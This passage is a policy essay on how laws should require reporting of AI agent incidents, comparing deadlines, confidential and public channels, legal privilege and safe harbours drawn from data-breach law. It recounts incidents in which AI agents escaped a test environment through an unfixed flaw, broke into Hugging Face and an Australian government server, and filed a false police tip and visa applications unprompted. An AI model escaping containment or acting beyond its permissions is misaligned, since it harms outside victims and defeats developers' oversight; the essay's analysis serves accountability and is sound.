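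The earlier break-ins by Anthropic's models show that victims can't be relied on to start the process. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the first happened in April and that Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations involved, and neither had noticed anything.

### Speed, accuracy and containment

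Arnold and Llerena argue that a small number of the most severe AI incidents need a rapid response from the police or others, but that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, could have more relaxed deadlines. This would let engineers concentrate on stopping the problem. If a fast report would interfere with that work, they suggest that the company send a simple notice at first and a thorough report once it has resolved the incident or officials ask for one.

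The full report seems to need a deadline longer than 72 hours. Outside investigators needed days with OpenAI's transcripts to explain the Hugging Face attack, so a detailed account due within 72 hours would have been mostly guesswork. Writing it might also have taken time from the people best able to contain the attack.

It is less convincing as a reason to delay the first notice, especially to a victim. OpenAI knew from mid-August about a way into an Australian government server but didn't warn Services Australia for nearly four weeks. Anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it in the meantime. Evidence can also be lost during a delay. If the agency kept its server logs for 90 days, the records from 18 June would have been deleted on 16 September. That was six days after OpenAI's email and six days before the agency first asked OpenAI for details.

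The victim may also be the only one who knows how much damage an incident has done. The Philadelphia tip turned out to be harmless because the police system had marked it as spam and no detective saw it. Anthropic couldn't tell from its own transcripts whether that had happened or whether detectives had spent the summer looking for an invented witness.

Early notice conflicts less with containment in these cases than after an ordinary theft. If a human thief is still inside the shop's network, publicity may prompt them to destroy evidence, which is one reason breach laws let the police ask for a delay. A developer can usually stop its own agent before notifying anyone. Stopping it doesn't always contain the incident, because the developer has to find every running copy, and the agent may have left behind access that someone else could use. But a confidential notice to the victim would rarely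 make either problem worse.

Short deadlines produce more false alarms. Suppose a developer investigates 100 suspicious events a year and 20 turn out to be real incidents. If it must send a notice for every suspicion, the authority receives 100 notices and the developer later withdraws 80 of them. That is manageable if each notice takes a few lines and withdrawal carries no penalty, but it could be intolerable if each one alarmed an outside organisation. The first notice should therefore require confirmation, such as a log showing that the agent entered the other organisation's system, but not an explanation of why it happened.

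The White House task force demands immediate disclosure but doesn't specify what a company must know before the clock starts. A better rule would give the developer 72 hours from learning that its agent had entered or altered an outside system to send a brief notice to both the authority and the organisation affected. A full report could follow a month later, with updates if the investigation was continuing. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Services Australia by about 18 August, but could have taken until mid-September to explain what happened.

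Legislators would have to set a deadline for looking for incidents, as well as for reporting them, to shorten the longer part of these delays. If Anthropic had been required to review its internet-connected agents' actions within 14 days, it might have found the Philadelphia tip by 1 August and told the police by 4 August, after 17 days instead of 81. But the review might not have identified the tip as a problem, because a model filling in a web form looks much like a model doing its job.

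## Public notice and confidential reports

Legislators also have to decide who may read a report. For data breaches they have created several channels, and a single theft can require a company to use most of them. If a publicly traded hospital group loses 40,000 patients' records in a ransomware attack, it must notify the patients and the federal health department. If the attack is material, it must also publish a filing for investors. Once CIRCIA's final rule takes effect, the group will probably have to send a confidential report to the cybersecurity agency CISA as well.

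### What each channel is good for

Breach notification letters exist so that patients can protect themselves. Patients don't need to know how the attackers got in, and the hospital has little reason to explain, because a patient's lawyer could quote the explanation in court.

The health department publishes a list of breaches that affect 500 or more people. Each entry gives the organisation's name, the number of people affected and the broad type of breach, such as hacking or theft, but hardly anything about the cause. Some state attorneys general publish the companies' letters, which allowed Bisogni to study 445 of them. A public list also lets outsiders notice missing reports, as when a patient whose records turn up for sale checks whether the hospital ever reported a breach.

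Investors can read an SEC filing within days of the company deciding that an incident is material, but so can attackers. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that its victim, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. The SEC's disclosure rule wasn't yet in force, but the gang had seen that it could use a duty to publish as another way to threaten victims.

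CIRCIA reports will be much more private. The statute exempts them from public records requests, and nobody may use a report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. Regulators generally can't base an enforcement action on information they got only from a report. CISA can therefore ask for technical details that no company would want to publish, use them to warn other likely targets, and publish anonymised findings every quarter.

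CIRCIA's reporting mandate has not yet taken effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and a separate programme can protect what they send from disclosure.

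| Channel | Who can read it | What it makes possible | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to individuals | The people affected | Cancelling cards, freezing credit | Explaining the cause |
| Published lists | Anyone | Comparing many breaches, noticing omissions | Giving more than the required details |
| SEC filings | Investors and everyone else | Pricing the damage | Technical detail, reports of doubtful cases |
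| CIRCIA reports | CISA and other agencies | Warning likely targets | Outside checks on the company or the agency |

### How lawyers limit the written record

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects a client's confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, and work-product protection covers material that one side prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After a breach, companies therefore often have an outside law firm hire the technical investigators, hoping a court will treat their findings as part of the legal work.

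Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied what this does to investigations. Between 2020 and 2022 they interviewed 69 people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They approached all ten law firms on more than two of the insurers' approved lists they had found, and spoke to lawyers from about 70% of them. Early participants were uncomfortable with being recorded, so one author took notes instead, and everyone interviewed could correct a summary of the findings.

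About half of the 23 lawyers told investigators, as standard practice, not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. When investigators wrote a report, lawyers usually helped shape it. One lawyer wanted "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled two or three days of argument over whether to say that a particular server was vulnerable.

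The lawyers worried most about written recommendations. If investigators suggest nine improvements and the company makes three, anyone who sues after the next breach can use the list as strong evidence against the company.

Many of the lawyers blamed two court rulings that ordered companies to hand over investigators' reports, one against the bank Capital One in 2020 and the other against the convenience-store chain Rutter's in 2021. In January 2021 the law firm Clark Hill lost a similar dispute with a client who had sued it over a cyberattack. In response, Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* asked Congress to create a new privilege for such investigations.

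Lawyers were more willing to allow a full report when the company's security had been good than when it had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. As a result, the written record is least complete for the breaches that other companies could learn most from.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are. They think lawyers exaggerate the danger, since most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit and few suits reach discovery. Lawyers who specialise in breaches also have a commercial reason to exaggerate it, because doing so keeps them in charge of the response. But the fear affects what people write whether or not it is justified, and the investigators confirmed that they were writing fewer reports.

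### Why this matters more for AI

A breach regulator can often do without a written report. One told Schwarcz and colleagues that calls with a company's lawyers and technical staff were often enough to establish whether the company had broken the law. That works when the regulator mainly wants to assign blame, but an authority that wants to prevent future AI incidents needs a record of why an agent acted as it did that it can compare with other cases a year later.

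Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still wanted to know about the Hugging Face break-in, drawing partly on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper. The list includes how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. Honest answers might reveal that the environment was badly secured and that staff had seen warning signs, and a breach lawyer would try to keep those admissions out of writing.

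An AI agent's transcript often includes its reasoning, whereas investigators have to reconstruct a human intruder's plans from scattered traces. Lawyers can limit the analysis of transcripts, but the transcripts exist before any lawyer gets involved, so a duty to preserve them is worth more than it would be after an ordinary breach.

The choice of investigator also matters. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that critics want AI companies to rely less on small nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research and more on established incident-response firms. Those firms know far more about intrusions, but they come from the industry in which Schwarcz and colleagues found lawyers discouraging written reports. The METR and Redwood researchers, by contrast, published their findings. A company that switched would have to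 agree in advance to let the new investigators publish.

### Who may read AI incident reports

The AI rules now in law mostly keep reports confidential. Bot Mutiny describes the New York provisions, and the office of Rep. Moran, the sponsor of the federal AI Incident Reporting Act, describes that bill's protections.

| Rule | What the public can see | Whom officials can share reports with |
|---|---|---|
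| California SB 53 | Reports are exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from January 2027 | Governor, legislature, federal government and other state agencies |
| New York RAISE Act | Reports are exempt from the freedom of information law; anonymised annual summary from 2028 | The summary goes to the governor and legislative leaders |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | The bill protects sensitive, classified and security-relevant information | Intelligence agencies and law enforcement, where appropriate |
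| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Authorities must protect trade secrets, source code and security interests | Regulators outside the EU that have a confidentiality agreement |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Companies should share information publicly | Companies should notify the government |

A public records exemption stops a journalist from getting the report from the state, but it doesn't by itself stop a plaintiff's lawyer from demanding the developer's own copy. New York's law gives nobody a right to sue under it, but it doesn't address suits under other laws. CIRCIA also keeps the report out of court, which gives much more protection to a company worried about lawsuits.

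Anonymous summaries may also contain little information. European authorities receive about 160,000 breach notifications a year, so they can publish averages that identify nobody. If California receives three AI reports in a year and one concerns a widely reported break-in, readers will recognise it. Officials could remove enough detail to prevent that, but the summary might then contain little more than the number of incidents. New York's summary will also be slow to appear. An incident that a developer reports in January 2027 won't be included in one for about a year, whereas CISA is supposed to publish every quarter.

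The limits on sharing between agencies are harder to justify. State laws require large developers to give officials assessments of the risks from models they use internally, and some of those laws restrict whom the officials can tell. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because these assessments may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and most states lack the expertise to act on it. They are more positive about Europe, where Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with outside governments. The United States would first need to sign an agreement guaranteeing confidentiality.

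However, companies may say less if they know a report will be shared with other agencies. A regulator told Schwarcz and colleagues that many lawyers assume sharing with one branch of government means sharing with all of them. One lawyer said the Federal Trade Commission often asked for anything a company had given to another agency. Sharing reports with law enforcement under H.R. 9477 could make companies similarly cautious. Limiting how agencies may use a report seems better than limiting which of them may read it, because an agency can still use the information to warn people even if it can't use it in a prosecution.

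Federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly" as separate practices, so a company that follows it does both. Hoefer reports that the guidance includes channels for sharing information about incidents with all three agencies. Hoefer also reports that the White House task force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for labs to report incidents. That process may soon give companies another federal recipient for their reports.

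### What publicity achieved after the Hugging Face break-in

The main argument for publishing is that officials don't have all the expertise. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, researchers, critics and employees of competing labs were analysing the break-in on blogs and social media. Arnold and Llerena call this outside scrutiny invaluable and note that some of the best questions came from OpenAI's own staff. Other developers searched their records and found similar incidents. A confidential report to one state office would have prompted none of this unless the office had passed the warning on.

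Publicity might also deter carelessness. The evidence from breaches is weak, as the small effects on share prices and sales suggest, but most breach notices are short and sound alike. A detailed public investigation may do more. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, reported in 2024 that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers into government email. Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. This is only one case, but no ordinary breach letter has had a comparable result.

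*Learning from Cyber Incidents* argues that any such board should publish as much as it can, because independent investigations are rare in cybersecurity and reliable accounts tend to disappear from the internet. The board itself had published only three reports when the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

The strongest argument for publication from the breach record is that it gives outsiders data. Bisogni read published letters and found that hacked companies took months to notice they had been hacked. Debevoise counted public filings and discovered how companies misused the SEC's form. Nobody outside government could have done either with confidential reports. Confidential reports also can't help outsiders check compliance. California's legislators already struggle to tell whether companies are obeying SB 53, and journalists can't find out for them because the reports are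 exempt from public records law.

### What secrecy protects

Secrecy is easiest to defend when a report describes a security flaw that nobody has fixed, such as the previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents used to escape. Hondagneu-Messner, McInerney and Raul (2022) similarly objected that the SEC's proposed cybersecurity disclosure rule, which had no exception for an active police investigation, could undermine the nation's security.

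This is a reason to delay publication rather than to prevent it. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. An AI model's tendency to break out of its limits may take much longer to fix, so waiting until the problem is solved could delay publication indefinitely. A fixed publication date, which officials could extend, would avoid that.

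Trade secrets are a weaker reason to keep reports confidential. A date, a short description and an explanation of why the incident qualifies shouldn't reveal how a developer trains its models. The concern is real if the authority also asks for transcripts, model details or monitoring methods, but it can keep those confidential and publish the rest.

The most serious concern about publishing reports is candour, because the risk of a lawsuit can make it cheaper for a company to stay silent. Suppose a report costs $50,000 to prepare, and publishing it adds a 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs $20 million. The report then costs $1.05 million on average. Under SB 53, with a one in ten chance of being caught and fined, silence costs at most $100,000 on average, so the company stays silent. If no plaintiff could obtain or use the report, it would cost only $50,000 and be worth making.

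The interviews suggest that this fear is real, but also that confidentiality alone won't produce candour. Lawyers used privilege to restrict what the company's own technical staff could read, which made it harder to fix the problem. In 2015, Congress also gave companies some protection for sharing threat information with the government, but seven years later it still decided it needed a mandatory law. A confidential channel probably has to come with a duty to use it and a minimum set of facts that companies must report.

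### Publishing in stages

An AI rule could get much of the benefit of both public notice and confidential reporting by requiring several documents for each incident. The developer's first notice and full report would be confidential. The public would get a short factual summary, and later as much of the full report as officials could safely release.

Security teams already use a labelling system that would help, the Traffic Light Protocol. The federal guidance is marked TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may share it. TLP:RED restricts information to named recipients, and the labels in between allow sharing within an organisation or a community. A developer could mark the details of an unfixed flaw TLP:RED, share a description of the agent's behaviour with other developers, and release the basic facts to everyone.

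| Document | Reader | Possible deadline | Date if the developer learned of the incident on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief notice | Authority and affected organisations | 72 hours | 23 July |
| Full report with evidence | Authority | 30 days | 19 August |
| Factual summary | Public | 30 days | 19 August |
| Full report without dangerous details | Public | 90 days | 18 October |

OpenAI moved faster than this schedule after the Hugging Face break-in. It went public on 21 July, and the outside investigators published in late August. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. The schedule would matter more for an incident that no outsider had noticed.

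Someone other than the company should decide whether disclosure can be delayed. The SEC's final rule lets the US attorney general postpone a filing if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken its customers' call records and disclosed the theft in July, after the Justice Department had approved two delays. Customers didn't know about the theft for nearly three months, which is a real drawback, but AT&T couldn't have postponed the filing just to avoid embarrassment. An AI authority could use the same test for delaying publication, but it should still warn anyone who needs to act.

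### Protecting the report without protecting the conduct

A safe harbour protects a company that meets certain conditions from a legal penalty or claim. Drafters need to be precise about what it covers. Suppose a developer's engineers ignore a warning that a test environment can reach the internet, and an agent then uses that access to break into a clinic's server. The developer reports everything within 72 hours.

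If the law protects the report, the clinic can't use it as evidence, and nobody can sue the developer for sending it. The clinic can still sue over the break-in and demand the server logs and the engineers' messages. If the law protects the conduct, the clinic can't sue, so it has to pay for the damage itself, and the next developer has less reason to take such a warning seriously.

Breach law offers a good model for the narrower protection. In Germany, an authority can't use a company's GDPR breach notification to fine that company unless the company agrees, but it can use evidence from other sources. CIRCIA likewise leaves the original logs and emails available to plaintiffs.

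Schwarcz and colleagues would go further, with a privilege for everything a company writes while responding to a cyber incident, including messages between its own technical staff. The company would keep the privilege even if it shared the material with regulators or insurers. In return, it would have to publish standard forensic facts that regulators and plaintiffs could both use. Work done before the incident would get no new protection, because almost all their interviewees thought confidentiality had little effect on it.

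This is a sensible exchange, but with AI it is harder to separate work done before an incident from work done after it. A hospital may respond to one serious breach in ten years, while a frontier developer investigates odd behaviour every day and could label most of its safety work as a response to some incident. One solution would be to start the privilege only when the developer files its first notice. That would keep earlier warnings open to discovery and give the developer a reason to report quickly.

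GovAI's proposal to test safe harbours in pilot schemes seems right given how little evidence there is. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it adds the more unusual idea that developers pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as long as they participate in good faith. A large developer might not notice a small deposit, so the amount would have to be substantial.

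A state could start a pilot with the fines that large developers can already face for breaking their own safety frameworks, since a candid incident report may well reveal such a violation. The state could promise to reduce or waive the fine if the developer reports on time, preserves its logs, warns the victims and fixes the fault. It should withdraw the promise if the developer lies or destroys evidence. Officials could then check what share of the incidents uncovered by outsiders had already been reported by developers, and whether that share rose during the pilot.

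This approach is in tension with Kesari's finding that identity theft fell further where companies had to notify a regulator. If fear of the attorney general caused that fall, a generous safe harbour would weaken the most effective part of the system. Narrow protection for the report carries much less of this risk, because the attorney general could still investigate the conduct.

### Whether agencies can use what they receive

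An authority that receives good reports still needs people who can understand them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up. Both government and AI companies recruit experts. Singer, Ziosi and 11 colleagues wrote the Carnegie study of SB 53. One of them has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

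The volume of evidence is also a problem. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers monitor their test models almost entirely with other AI systems because people can't read that much data. A state emergency office that received the transcripts of one large incident would need similar tools and staff who know when to distrust them.

Forms designed to record attacks by people may not fit incidents in which an AI model acts without instruction. CISA's new form, which Mascellino describes, asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. Hugging Face, as a victim, could have answered that easily, but Anthropic would have struggled to describe 20 visa applications that its own model submitted through a public website. The agency would need a category for uninstructed actions before it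 could count them.

Officials also do not always know what they want the information for. According to official figures cited in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026), the federal government has 13 incident reporting forms and 10 websites, and only three of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements accept another agency's form. Healey argues that governments should first decide which actions a report is meant to support, then choose a deadline and questions that suit them.

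Collecting more reports won't automatically show how much harm incidents cause or whether things are improving. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the Costs* (2025) found that American policymakers still couldn't answer either question after years of cybersecurity rules. California's first AI summary is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028, so outsiders can't yet judge what either state does with its reports.

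Companies also need useful information in return for their reports. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses getting timely, usable information to the right people. CNAS recommends holding regular joint exercises, setting up a process for reviewing incidents afterwards, and including AI companies in the centre that shares information about AI threats. GovAI notes that Europe's rules don't require developers to share lessons with each other routinely, and wants authorities to make sure that they do.

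This needn't be expensive, because there are so few frontier developers. An authority that learned of a new way for agents to escape a test environment could remove the reporting company's name, describe the behaviour to every other developer within a few days, and ask each to search its logs and reply by a set date. The replies would show how common the fault was, and the developers would have a reason to keep reporting.
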